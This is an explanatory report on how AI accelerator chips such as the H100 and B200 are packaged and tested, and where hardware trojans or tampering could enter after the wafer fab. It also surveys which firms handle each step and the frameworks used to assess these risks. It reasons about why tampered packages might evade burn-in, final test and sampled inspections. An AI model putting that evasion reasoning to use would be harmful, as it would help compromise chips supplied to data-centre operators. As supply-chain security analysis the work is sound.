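# Tampering with AI chips after the wafer fab: packaging, substrates and final test

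## How an AI chip is packaged and tested after the wafer is made

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running neural networks. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, announced in 2022, and its successor, the B200. The transistors in these chips come from a wafer fab, a factory that prints circuits on silicon discs 300 mm across. The chips can't be used straight from the fab because they have no memory beside them and their electrical contacts are far too small and close together to solder to a circuit board. Other production lines, some run by other companies, cut up the wafer, join the pieces to memory, mount each assembly on its own small board and test the result. The industry calls this work packaging and test.

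Packaging matters for security because people and machines handle every chip again after the wafer fab has finished its inspections. Someone at this stage could in principle insert a hardware trojan, a deliberate, hidden change to hardware that leaks data, alters behaviour or causes failure. The structure of the package determines which parts such a change could affect.

The H100 has a single die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, at its centre. The die has an area of 814 mm² and contains 80 billion transistors (Nvidia, 2022). It is close to the maximum size, because a lithography machine can print at most about 830 mm² in one exposure, a limit known as the reticle size. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die. The design has places for six stacks, and the H100 uses five. To get past the reticle limit with the B200, Nvidia put two dies of nearly full reticle size side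 by side, with eight memory stacks around them. The two dies have 208 billion transistors in total (Tirumala and Wong, 2024, *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*).

### Wafer sort and dicing

Testing starts while the dies are still part of the wafer. In wafer sort, a machine called a prober presses fine needles onto the contacts of one die after another, and a tester sends in signals and compares the output with the expected result. John (2017), in *Test Flow for Advanced Packages (2.5D/SLIM/3D)*, a white paper from the assembly company Amkor, puts the number of needles at about 20,000. At five grams of force each, they load the probe card with more than 100 kg. A die running at full speed under the needles gets hot enough to damage itself, so the test takes place below freezing.

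Wafer sort used to check only whether a die worked, and left the question of how fast to a later test. Packages with many dies changed the economics. John writes the yield of a finished package (the share that works) as a product:

Y(package) = Y(substrate) × Y(interposer) × Y(die 1) × Y(die 2) × …

A B200 has twelve parts: two GPU dies, eight memory stacks, an interposer and a substrate. If each part had a 99% chance of being good, the whole package would be good about 89% of the time (0.99¹²). About one package in nine would be scrapped, usually with eleven good parts in it. The test-equipment maker Teradyne (2026) expects the average data-centre GPU to sell for about $28,000 by 2030, and concludes that manufacturers have to test dies, memory stacks and part-built modules separately.

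In a 2024 keynote on wafer testing, Joe Parks of Intel defined a "known good die", the industry's term, as one that passes under stress in all the test conditions, including high temperature to expose latent defects and high voltage and frequency to weed out weak parts. The aim is to reproduce the packaged chip's final test on the bare die. Intel also tests dies again one at a time after cutting them apart.

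Cutting the wafer into dies is called dicing. An IEEE roadmap on chip packaging shows three methods in use: a saw, a laser, and a plasma that etches the lanes between the dies.

The memory is made and tested separately. According to the probe-card company FormFactor, the maker of an HBM stack tests the individual memory and logic dies, discards the bad ones, stacks the rest, and tests the stacks again before separating them. TechInsights (2025), a firm that takes chips apart, examined a B200 and found SK hynix stacks, each with eight memory dies above a controller die. The package's eight stacks therefore contain 72 dies, in addition to the two that Nvidia designed.

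### Making the interposer

The GPU and the memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that connects them. TSMC's process for joining dies on an interposer and mounting the result on a substrate is called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Both the H100 and the B200 depend on it.

In the classic version, the interposer is a slice of silicon. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, reports that it is made in a wafer-fab environment before any die is attached. Technicians lay down several levels of copper wiring and build tiny capacitors in deep trenches to steady the supply voltage. They also make through-silicon vias, vertical copper plugs that carry signals and power through the silicon. According to *Physical Security Roadmap for Heterogeneous Integration Technology*,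 machines make these vias by etching deep holes, lining them with insulating oxide, adding a thin seed layer of titanium and copper, filling the holes with copper and polishing away the excess.

The interposer also comes from a wafer fab, but it is made on a different line from the GPU, with different tools. John mentions two or three metal layers at the 90 nm or 65 nm generation, which dates from the 2000s. The interposer normally contains no transistors. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, another TSMC paper, by Hou, Lee and colleagues, notes that it "does not carry any functional circuits", which is why engineers call the arrangement 2.5D and reserve "3D" for working chips stacked on working chips. Active interposers are the exception. *PlaceIT* (2025), a study of how to wire up multi-die packages, distinguishes passive silicon interposers,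 which have only metal layers, from active ones, which also have transistors, and classes CoWoS as passive.

Makers test interposers far less thoroughly than dies. According to John, they often use several vias for each connection, so that one bad via doesn't break it, and may then skip testing. If a customer wants a test, the factory adds chains of test wiring at chosen spots and measures only those. If the chains conduct, the factory assumes that the interposer's other wires are good. John's paper describes practice in the mid-2010s, when interposers were smaller and cheaper, and TSMC's current testing may be stricter.

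### The chip-on-wafer step

The first half of CoWoS is the chip-on-wafer step. A placement machine sets the known good GPU dies and the HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer. Solder-tipped copper pillars called microbumps, 30 to 60 µm apart, join each die to the wiring below. Even an older Xilinx part, one of the first products to use CoWoS, has more than 50,000 microbumps under each die and more than 200,000 on the interposer, according to an IEEE lecture on packaging.

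A liquid resin called underfill then flows into the narrow gap beneath the dies and hardens around the bumps. Without it, the joints would take all the strain when the parts heat up and expand by different amounts. Moulding compound, a stiffer filled resin, fills the space between and around the dies and turns the wafer into a single flat slab.

The copper vias still end inside the silicon, so the factory grinds the back of the wafer to expose their lower ends. John gives a thickness of about 800 µm for a full wafer and 100 µm for a thinned interposer. No one can check a connection from the top of the interposer to the bottom until this grinding is done. The factory then forms larger solder bumps, called C4 bumps, on the exposed face and cuts the wafer into modules, each with its GPU and memory in place.

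Partly assembled modules can also go through an electrical test, either a simple check for broken and shorted connections or a fuller check of function. John adds that some companies skip this test to save money when the incoming parts have a very high yield.

### The on-substrate step

In the second half of CoWoS, the on-substrate step, the module goes onto the package substrate, a small multilayer board that carries power and signals between the interposer and the main circuit board. A few specialist manufacturers supply these substrates. Heat melts the C4 bumps, which bond the module to the substrate, and a second underfill protects them.

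Joining the silicon to the organic substrate is difficult because silicon hardly expands with heat and the substrate expands a good deal. Both warp, yet thousands of bumps still have to meet their pads. Hou and colleagues call this step a technology bottleneck for interposers whose long side reaches 75 to 85 mm. Hu and colleagues built a 70 by 76 mm test package with a 43 by 58 mm interposer, three processor dies and eight memory stacks.

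The last part added is either a metal lid, with a heat-conducting film between it and the silicon, or a stiffening ring that leaves the top of the dies exposed for a cooler. Solder balls on the underside will later join the package to its board. The underfill, moulding compound and substrate now hide the interposer and the bumps, so inspecting them requires X-rays or a similar technique, or cutting the package open.

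### Burn-in, final test and system-level test

Semiconductors that fail early tend to do so in their first hours of hard use. Burn-in triggers these failures in the factory by running finished packages at high temperature and raised voltage until the weak ones fail. In a slide presentation, Parks places burn-in after assembly, along with final test and system-level test, and notes that it is worth moving as much testing as possible to earlier stages.

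Final test is the electrical test of the finished package. The tester measures performance, and the package passes if it meets the minimum figures on the chip's data sheet. Some of this testing can't be done earlier, because some faults arise only once the chip is packaged. For that reason, Senthilkumar (2025), in *HPC Test Challenges in the Era of Chiplet*, assigns the checks for assembly defects and full-speed operation to the package-level test.

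In system-level test, the chip runs under conditions close to real use. Each socket on the test machine belongs to a small working computer, which for a GPU can be an ordinary PC, and the chip goes through a complete start-up. John reports that this takes 90 to 300 seconds per part, commonly with twelve sockets working in parallel. Final test has since become more similar. Chip Scale Review (2021) observed that it was turning into a system-level step, with checks on start-up and on whether the firmware and software ran. Around these stages, the factory also writes permanent data into the chip, such as its identity. A part that passes is ready to ship.

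### Three kinds of CoWoS

TSMC sells CoWoS in three versions, which differ in what the interposer is made from.

CoWoS-S uses one continuous piece of silicon as its interposer. It has been in production since 2012, and TSMC's *CoWoS* product page gives its upper limit as 3.3 times the reticle size, or about 2,700 mm². An interposer that large does not fit in one lithography exposure, so the fab prints it in sections and stitches them together. Hu and colleagues explain why this becomes difficult at around four reticles. The extra exposures slow production, the seams are hard to align, and losses rise because a single defect can ruin an interposer and each wafer yields only a few.

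CoWoS-R replaces the silicon interposer with redistribution layers, which are copper wiring in layers of polymer. These layers are flexible, which reduces stress on the solder joints beneath them, but their wiring is coarser than silicon's, with lines and gaps at least 2 µm wide. TSMC has made CoWoS-R in volume since 2023.

CoWoS-L combines the two. Most of the interposer is moulding compound with a few wide wires on each face, but wherever two dies need a dense connection, TSMC embeds a small silicon bridge with the fine wiring of CoWoS-S. Hu and colleagues describe a process in which the factory grows copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer, places tested bridges between them, fills the gaps with moulding compound, polishes the surface flat and adds a wiring layer on top before attaching the dies. Their test package held more than ten bridges. If a bridge is defective, TSMC loses a small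 chip rather than a matchbox-sized slab of silicon. TSMC can also use the same bridge design in several products. *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* (Yu, 2021) lists embedded active chips, which contain transistors, as an option for CoWoS-L.

The H100 uses CoWoS-S packaging, according to the title of TechInsights' *NVIDIA H100 Hopper TSMC CoWoS-S Flip Chip Ball Grid Array*. Nvidia switched to CoWoS-L for the B200. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025, "As we move into Blackwell, we will use largely CoWoS-L" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*). TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) confirmed the switch from a chip taken out of a Supermicro server, and called it Nvidia's first use of silicon bridges. An H100 therefore has one interposer die to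 examine, while a B200's interposer is made up of several separately manufactured pieces.

### How feature size grows

Each level of the package has coarser features than the one above it, and the overall range of sizes is very large. On average, each transistor on the H100 takes up about 0.01 µm² of the chip's area, including empty space, which is a square roughly 0.1 µm on a side.

Interposer wires are several times wider. Those in the Xilinx part are 0.4 µm wide, according to the IEEE lecture. Hu and colleagues report minimum widths of 0.8 µm and 2 µm for two types of bridge. Occamy is an academic accelerator whose designers published unusually full details. Its memory wires are 2.5 µm wide, according to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026).

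Bumps are larger still. Their size is usually given as a pitch, the distance between the centres of adjacent bumps. *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on arranging many dies in a package, gives pitches of 30 to 60 µm for microbumps, 150 to 200 µm for C4 bumps and 500 to 1,000 µm for the balls between package and board. C4 pitches have been shrinking. Chip Scale Review (2022) put CoWoS at about 130 µm, and Hou and colleagues discuss 100 µm. Yu uses 10 µm as a benchmark for traces on the substrate. Traces on an ordinary circuit board are on the order of 100 µm wide.

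| Level | Feature | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| GPU die | Transistor, with its share of the area | 0.1 µm across |
| Interposer | Wire width | 0.4–2.5 µm |
| Die to interposer | Microbump pitch | 30–60 µm |
| Package substrate | Trace width | 10 µm |
| Interposer to substrate | C4 bump pitch | 100–200 µm |
| Circuit board | Trace width | 100 µm |
| Substrate to board | Solder-ball pitch | 500–1,000 µm |

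At a microbump pitch of 45 µm, the silicon above each bump has room for about 200,000 transistors at the H100's density. Equipment that can inspect every solder ball on a package may not be able to resolve a single wire on the interposer, let alone a logic gate.

### Which signals cross which level

The pitches also determine where each signal can go. Memory traffic needs thousands of wires. The H100 has ten memory controllers, each 512 bits wide, so 5,120 data wires run between the GPU and its five memory stacks. Together they carry 3 terabytes a second, or a little under 5 gigabits a second per wire. Running each wire at this modest speed saves energy, but only an interposer can fit that many wires into the space. The wires are also short. On Occamy, every memory wire is under 5 mm long.

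NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, instead uses a small number of fast lanes. The H100's NVLink moves 900 gigabytes a second over 18 links, each with two lanes in each direction at 100 gigabits a second per lane. The total of 72 lanes is small enough for the coarse bumps and traces of a substrate. PCIe, the standard connection to the host computer, also runs through the substrate and adds 128 gigabytes a second.

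HBM traffic therefore stays on the interposer, as does the traffic between the two GPU dies of a B200. Tirumala and Wong put the die-to-die traffic at 10 terabytes a second and the memory traffic at 8. The chip's NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes a second. By these figures, about ten times as much data moves inside the package as leaves it over NVLink.

Power, PCIe, NVLink and the slow lines for clocks, reset, test and debugging all pass through the substrate. Power takes up many of the connections. Occamy's designers kept the current below 540 milliamperes in each C4 pad and below 34 milliamperes in each through-silicon via. At those limits, a fully loaded pad needs about sixteen vias, and every 100 amperes of supply current needs at least 185 pads, plus as many for the return current.

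Everything that reaches the substrate first passes through the interposer, so the interposer carries all of the chip's signals, while the substrate carries only power and the signals that leave the package. The memory (HBM) stacks also have some connection to the outside. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) describes how, on Occamy, some of the stacks' digital input and output runs to the edge of the interposer and out through C4 pads. These connections are separate from the data wires between processor and memory, and are most likely used for test and control.

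### What a hardware trojan is

Engineers usually describe a hardware trojan as having two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a rare sequence of data, a count of clock cycles or a certain temperature. The payload is the resulting effect, which may be to leak a secret, compute a wrong result or stop the chip. Until the trigger occurs, the chip can meet its full specification. A five-minute system-level test that runs programs chosen in advance is unlikely to produce a trigger condition that an attacker chose because it is rare.

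Some trojans have no trigger. They either act from the moment the chip is first powered on, like a wire that constantly leaks a signal, or work by slowly wearing the chip out. Their effects are already present during burn-in and final test, so to get through, those effects must be either invisible to the tests or small enough to fall within normal variation.

Definitions of a hardware trojan vary in scope. *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, a 2022 survey by Xi, Khan and colleagues from the University of Florida, starts with the common meaning, which is logic gates added to or removed from a design. It extends this to "package-level" trojans, which are malicious components placed in the package. The survey treats altered materials as a separate class of attack, such as a changed resin recipe that leaves gaps in the underfill and makes the chip fail early. Under the broader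 definition, which covers any deliberate and hidden change to hardware, the altered resin is also a trojan, with early failure as its payload and no trigger.

A powerful trojan can need very little logic. Xi and colleagues cite a design, demonstrated by Samuel King and others in 2008, that used 1,341 extra gates to give an attacker complete high-level access to a processor. At about four transistors per gate and the H100's transistor density, those gates would cover a square about 7 µm on a side, much less than the space between two microbumps. But King's gates were inside the processor and used the logic around them. Passive interposers and substrates have no transistors, so an attacker at the packaging stage who wanted logic would have to add another piece of silicon. Otherwise, the attacker could change only wires, bumps and materials.

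## What counts as tampering the wafer fab would not see

From here on, "tampering" means a deliberate, hidden change that someone makes to a chip after the wafer fab last inspects the processor die, or in a part of the package that this fab never handles. It covers only changes made before the finished package leaves final test. For example, after the fab's last inspection, someone could bond an extra piece of silicon next to a GPU or write a weak key into the chip's fuses, the one-time-programmable bits that store its identity, settings and keys. Someone could also reroute a wire in the interposer, which never passes through the processor's fab.

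Here, "the wafer fab" means the one that makes the processor. Memory dies come from other fabs, so a malicious circuit in an HBM stack falls within the definition even if someone at the memory maker's own fab put it there.

### What the definition leaves out

Most research on hardware trojans concerns changes to a die during design or fabrication, according to Jain, Zhou and Guin's *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2021). These changes can be extremely hard to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues studied electron-microscope images of four chips, from the 90 nm to the 28 nm generation. Designers build digital logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits picked from a library. In each chip's library, the team found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or nearly the same,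 from the back of the die. Most pairs consisted of a circuit and its logical inverse. By swapping such cells, the team gave Ibex, a small processor core, a backdoor that raises an attacker's privileges.

One person with access to the design files on their way to the fab could make such a swap, and the fab would then print the trojan without noticing it. This die trojan is not tampering as defined here, because it enters before the fab's last inspection. The distinction matters because an inspector can look for a die trojan by comparing the die with its intended layout, but even a perfect match would not rule out tampering with the interposer, the memory or the substrate.

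Counterfeiters lie about what a part is or where it came from, usually for money. *ToSHI* (Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, 2022), a University of Florida study of multi-die packages, counts a die as counterfeit if it is unlicensed, below specification, falsely marked, used but sold as new, or made by an unauthorised contractor. By this definition, a second-hand memory stack sold as new is counterfeit even if nobody has altered its circuits.

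Counterfeiting and tampering overlap when a fake part also does something the genuine part would not. Xi and colleagues give a standard list of seven kinds of counterfeit, one of which is "tampered". MITRE's *CAPEC-520*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes a fake network card for a firewall. The card works normally except that it lets the attacker's traffic through unchecked. A substitute die that behaved like this inside a GPU package would be both a counterfeit and an example of tampering.

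Stealing a design does not change the chip, although it can help someone tamper later. Vashistha and colleagues note that a company with an interposer's layout can work out from the wiring which dies connect to each other and what those dies may do. A company that also assembles the package understands the whole design and could hide a change better.

An accidental defect can be physically identical to sabotage. A gap in the underfill weakens the solder joints whether a technician left it on purpose or the resin was too thick. Intent still matters because factories design their checks to catch accidents. According to Vashistha and colleagues, packaging inspections focus on reliability and barely deal with security, and inspectors apply destructive inspections only to random samples. Sampling works well for a fault that affects a whole batch, but if an attacker altered one package in 10,000,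 an inspector who cut open 100 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding an altered one.

Altering memory stacks or substrates on their way to the packaging plant counts as tampering during production, because they arrive before final test. Areno (2020), in *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, an Intel white paper, lists physical alteration in transit as a separate attack and notes that it can follow the most extensive tests. Diverting finished GPUs on their way to a data centre belongs in that category and happens too late to count here.

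### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about packaging and test rests on four premises:

1. **Access.** Someone at the stage can reach the part, or the machines and data that determine how it turns out.
2. **Effect.** A change at that stage can achieve something an attacker wants.
3. **Survival.** The change gets through every later test and inspection.
4. **Reach.** The attacker can make the change on enough units, or on the right ones.

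An attack needs all four premises to hold at once, and a premise that holds for the interposer may fail for the substrate. The later sections therefore check the premises separately for each stage.

An altered underfill resin meets some of the premises more easily than others. Access is fairly easy, since Xi and colleagues think that changing a packaging material takes little advanced knowledge. But the effect is limited to unreliability and early failure, and the timing is difficult because the weakness has to stay hidden during burn-in and then show up within the chip's working life. Reach is also a problem if the attacker is targeting a particular victim, because a batch of resin goes into whatever packages are on the line that day.

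A die with its own logic could do far more than bad resin, but it takes up space and needs power. Areno notes that unusual power draw or data throughput may expose a trojan component once it is switched on. Changing every unit would reach every customer, but would also give inspectors the most chances to find the change. Whether tampering goes undetected also depends on the honesty of the people running the tests. Areno treats falsifying test results as a separate attack, which doesn't alter the chip but can conceal someone else's alteration.

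The US government divides the problem similarly. In August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) released guidance on threats to custom chips during their development. Rambus (2026), a company that sells chip-security technology, reports that the guidance covers packaging and delivery and describes each threat by five factors: access, technology, investment, value of effect and targetability. Access, value of effect and targetability correspond closely to the premises of access, effect and reach. Technology and investment describe what an attacker needs, which the four premises leave implicit. No separate factor covers survival. The guidance deals mainly with single-die packages, so multi-die packages like those of the H100 and B200 fall outside its primary scope.

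The premises establish at most that an attack is possible, not that anyone has tampered with an AI chip in this way. MITRE rates inserting a counterfeit component during assembly as low in likelihood and high in severity, but its entry gives no figures to support either rating. It assumes a highly skilled attacker who can either build convincing parts or get inside the manufacturer or one of its suppliers.

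### Can anyone insert a trojan after packaging begins?

Published work appears to conflict on this point. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, examine what happens when attackers at different points in the supply chain cooperate. They adapt Areno's seven stages of a chip's life and add an eighth:

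- concept
- design
- integration, which combines the designer's own circuits with bought-in ones
- manufacturing
- testing
- provisioning, which loads data and keys
- deployment and use
- end of life

Packaging has no stage of its own. Rekhi and colleagues place it within manufacturing, alongside fabrication.

They then work through an example in which the attacker wants to insert a trojan. They conclude this is possible only in the "pre-packaging stages", which they identify as design, integration and manufacturing, and not in provisioning, deployment or end of life. They call testing critical because a compromised test stage could let trojans through.

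Jain and colleagues say that an attacker can insert a trojan at any stage up to assembly and packaging. A dishonest packaging company could add the package-level trojans that Xi and colleagues describe. Vashistha and colleagues extend the idea to the interposer. In one of their scenarios, the interposer's maker is dishonest but the assembler is honest. The maker could alter the wiring or vias, or add trojan logic if the interposer has transistors. If the assembler is also dishonest, the two could tamper more stealthily.

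Most of the conflict comes from the word "trojan". Earlier in their example, Rekhi and colleagues acknowledge that trojans can also sit in circuit boards and firmware, and they limit the example to trojan circuits inserted into the chip. A chip goes onto its circuit board after packaging, so they can't mean that all trojans must be inserted before packaging. Their claim makes sense if it is about logic inside a die. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Vashistha and colleagues dispute that. The late changes they describe involve added components, interposers and materials, and none requires a packaging plant to build new transistors into a finished processor.

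| Change | Trojan in Rekhi and colleagues' example | Trojan for Xi and colleagues or Vashistha and colleagues | Tampering as defined here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped logic cell in the processor die | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra die in the package | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered wire in a passive interposer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered underfill resin | No | No, a material attack | Yes |

The sources differ on which stages need watching. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), guidance on reprogrammable chips known as FPGAs, includes the compromise of "system assembly, keying, or provisioning" among its ten threats. A false key can defeat a chip's security even when every circuit is intact. Leaving out provisioning is still reasonable for anyone looking only for changes to circuits, because loading a key adds no gates. Rekhi and colleagues say that NIST plans to extend the analysis to 3D heterogeneous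 integration, in which manufacturers stack separately made dies in one package. Their present conclusion is therefore weak evidence that advanced packaging is safe.

### NIST's severity scale

Rekhi and colleagues score each group of cooperating attackers from 0 to 10. For trojan insertion, the designer, integrator and manufacturer together score 10. The score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They infer that a malicious designer is a greater risk than a malicious manufacturer, with the integrator between the two. A designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs, whereas a manufacturer must add hardware to a finished layout, where inspectors can find it more easily. They also reason that more attackers would insert more trojans, which raises the chance that at least one escapes detection.

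The paper stresses that its scale is relative, meaning that it ranks groups without measuring the distance between them. Removing the designer lowers the score by four points and removing the manufacturer lowers it by two, but this does not mean the designer is twice as dangerous. The paper also calls the scale linear, which could mislead readers on this point. It suggests that analysts who need finer distinctions build their own scales around what matters to them, such as how long an attack takes or how likely it is to succeed.

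Ranking the designer above the manufacturer is plausible as a general rule, but work by Dorschel and colleagues weakens one reason for it. The attacker they describe, who may be a fab employee, swaps one cell for another of the same width and adds no hardware. The attacker still has to know which cell to swap, so the designer keeps an advantage in knowledge.

The scale can't rank a packaging company separately, because it scores manufacturing as a whole. Such a company probably knows much less than the designer about the logic inside each die, but it may know a good deal about how the dies connect. Vashistha and colleagues expect the assembler to have access to the interposer's design and the dies' specifications.

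### A hard case: TSMC's own interposers

The definition is hardest to apply when TSMC makes the interposer in its own plant, because TSMC also makes Nvidia's processor dies and joins them to the interposer. Vashistha and colleagues name TSMC as both a foundry and an assembly and test company. Saying that the wafer fab would not see a change may seem odd when the change happened within the same company.

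The difficulty goes away if "wafer fab" means the production line that makes the processor, along with that line's inspections. The interposer comes from a different line, so inspecting the GPU wafers reveals nothing about it. A deliberate, hidden change to the interposer therefore counts as tampering, whenever it happens during the interposer's manufacture. If "wafer fab" meant the whole company, an altered interposer would count as tampering when it came from an outside supplier but not when it came from TSMC, even though the finished chip would behave identically.

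Some security researchers propose using the interposer as the root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour all other security checks assume. Williams (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, surveys designs in which an active interposer, one with transistors, monitors dies from untrusted makers. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) adds that a trusted domestic plant could make such an interposer, because older manufacturing technology is good enough. These proposals depend on the interposer's maker being honest. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019), an early proposal of this kind, concedes in a footnote that concern about attackers in the supply chain "may also apply to advanced packaging".

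Common ownership does affect the access premise, because if TSMC makes and assembles everything except the memory and the substrate, fewer outsiders handle the interposer or see its layout. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Security Risks Underestimated* cites Mick Posner of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, who thinks a malicious die is unlikely to get into the supply chain when one company owns both sides of a design and knows its suppliers. He was speaking of companies that split their own processors into several dies, but the reasoning applies to an in-house interposer too. It is less reassuring about employees. Areno lists insiders as a threat at every stage of a chip's life, and one working on the interposer line could act without the company's knowledge.

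## Who packages and tests AI chips

More outsiders can reach an unfinished GPU when TSMC contracts out more of the packaging. For most AI accelerators, TSMC makes the interposer and bonds the dies to it, then gives part of the remaining work to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs). ASE, based in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, is the largest OSAT and has owned its former rival SPIL since 2018. Amkor, another OSAT, has its headquarters in Arizona and most of its factories in Asia.

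None of these companies publishes which chips pass through which plant, so the map below is more reliable for the locations of plants than for the products they handle.

| Step | Who does it | Where | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer | TSMC; UMC for some packages assembled elsewhere | Taiwan; Singapore | Company statements |
| Chip-on-wafer step | TSMC; some work at SPIL | Taiwan | Company statements for TSMC, trade press for SPIL |
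| On-substrate step | TSMC, ASE, SPIL, Amkor | Taiwan, South Korea | Mostly trade press |
| Burn-in and final test | King Yuan, ASE, SPIL, Amkor | Taiwan, South Korea | Mostly trade press |
| Packaging and test in the US | Amkor, later also TSMC | Arizona | Company plans |

### TSMC's plants and their capacity

TSMC has packaging plants, which it calls advanced backend fabs, in Hsinchu, Taoyuan, Taichung, Miaoli and Tainan. When it opened the Miaoli plant in June 2023, it said the plant could process more than a million wafers a year across all its advanced packaging processes. The plant also does testing. In August 2024 TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux, and it has begun work on another packaging site in Chiayi.

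In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said that TSMC would add 13 more leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, but not how many of them would do packaging. He also said that packaging capacity "is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

TSMC doesn't publish its monthly CoWoS output, so all the available figures are outside estimates. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese reporting, puts capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of a figure between the two. These estimates are consistent, but they may share a source. By area, a wafer has room for at most 26 of the largest CoWoS-S interposers, but fewer fit because interposers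 are rectangular and wafers are round.

Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and management expected a share in the low teens for 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the January 2026 earnings call. TSMC's total revenue in 2025 was about $122 billion, so packaging accounted for more than $12 billion. ASE told investors in February 2025 that it expected revenue of about $1.6 billion that year from its comparable business, which includes testing, up from about $600 million in 2024. On those figures, TSMC's packaging business was seven or eight times the size of ASE's. Revenue is only a rough guide to volume, because TSMC's packaging revenue includes phone chips and the making of interposers, and ASE may earn only a modest fee for mounting a module that someone else built.

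Nvidia and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Morgan Stanley analysts expect AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). Because the total is growing, Nvidia could package more chips even if its share falls.

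### Which half of CoWoS leaves TSMC

TSMC outsourced the on-substrate step first. Taiwanese trade press reported in November 2021 that the company was doing the chip-on-wafer step itself and sending some of the resulting modules to ASE, SPIL and Amkor for mounting, particularly for chips made in small numbers. The split makes commercial sense. Mounting a module on a substrate resembles the flip-chip assembly that OSATs have done for decades, whereas the chip-on-wafer step needs equipment closer to a wafer fab's, and a mistake in that step can ruin both a GPU and its memory.

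TSMC outsourced the chip-on-wafer step later and on a smaller scale. In 2024 Taiwanese media reported that TSMC had agreed for the first time to give SPIL some of this work, with production to begin in 2025. TSMC has not published the terms or the volume. Jensen Huang was visiting SPIL in Taichung in January 2025 when he spoke about Nvidia's move to CoWoS-L. The visit shows that SPIL matters to Nvidia, but it doesn't show which steps SPIL performs.

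The two halves offer very different opportunities for tampering. A worker on the chip-on-wafer line handles bare dies and an exposed interposer, before any resin covers the connections. An on-substrate contractor receives a module that already has its underfill and moulding compound, and would have to damage it to reach the microbumps. The contractor's easiest points of access are therefore the C4 bumps, the substrate and anything else added to the package at that stage. A company that does both halves has both kinds of access.

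OSATs also sell CoWoS-like packages of their own design, and TSMC's work on these can end with the processor wafer. Most of the new demand for them seems to come from server CPUs. TSMC's CoWoS lines are full and it gives AI accelerators priority, so CPU orders go to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). The same report forecasts that ASE and SPIL's combined capacity for CoWoS-like packages will pass Amkor's for the first time in 2027. In July 2026, Taiwan's Central News Agency also named Powertech, another Taiwanese OSAT, among the companies picking up overflow orders.

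The largest accelerators stay at TSMC because of their package size. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the October 2026 earnings call, quotes Wei as saying that TSMC is mass-producing packages five times the reticle size and developing versions of nine and fourteen times. Wei believed no other company could yet make the five-reticle version. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, a customer with a package that large can't have the chip-on-wafer step done elsewhere.

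### Amkor in Korea and Arizona

Amkor's main plant for advanced packages is in Songdo, near Incheon in South Korea. Statementdog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary and transcript of Amkor's July 2026 earnings call, reports that Amkor expected to have four products with interposers and four with high-density fan-out, which uses fine polymer wiring in place of a silicon interposer, in volume production during the year. The largest project was a CPU. Packages with silicon bridges, which are used in CoWoS-L and therefore in the B200, would reach volume production only after 2028. Until then, Amkor is unlikely to assemble many packages like the B200's from start to finish with its own technology, although it could still mount modules that TSMC has already built.

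Amkor already works on Nvidia's data-centre products. When the two companies announced a partnership on 23 July 2026, Amkor (2026) listed data-centre processors and networking chips among the Nvidia platforms it supports, but the release doesn't name a GPU or a plant.

Under the agreement, Nvidia pays in advance to help expand Amkor's US capacity, and the companies develop packaging and test methods together. The headline of Amkor's release applies the $1.5 billion figure to the whole agreement, as does Reuters' *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal* (2026), but the release doesn't give the size of the prepayment. On the July call, a questioner called the $1.5 billion a prepayment. Management replied that it expected the prepayment in 2027 and would count it as revenue gradually as it delivered services, under an agreement lasting five to ten years. If $1.5 billion were the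 agreement's whole value, it would average $150 million to $300 million a year, which is small beside TSMC's packaging revenue.

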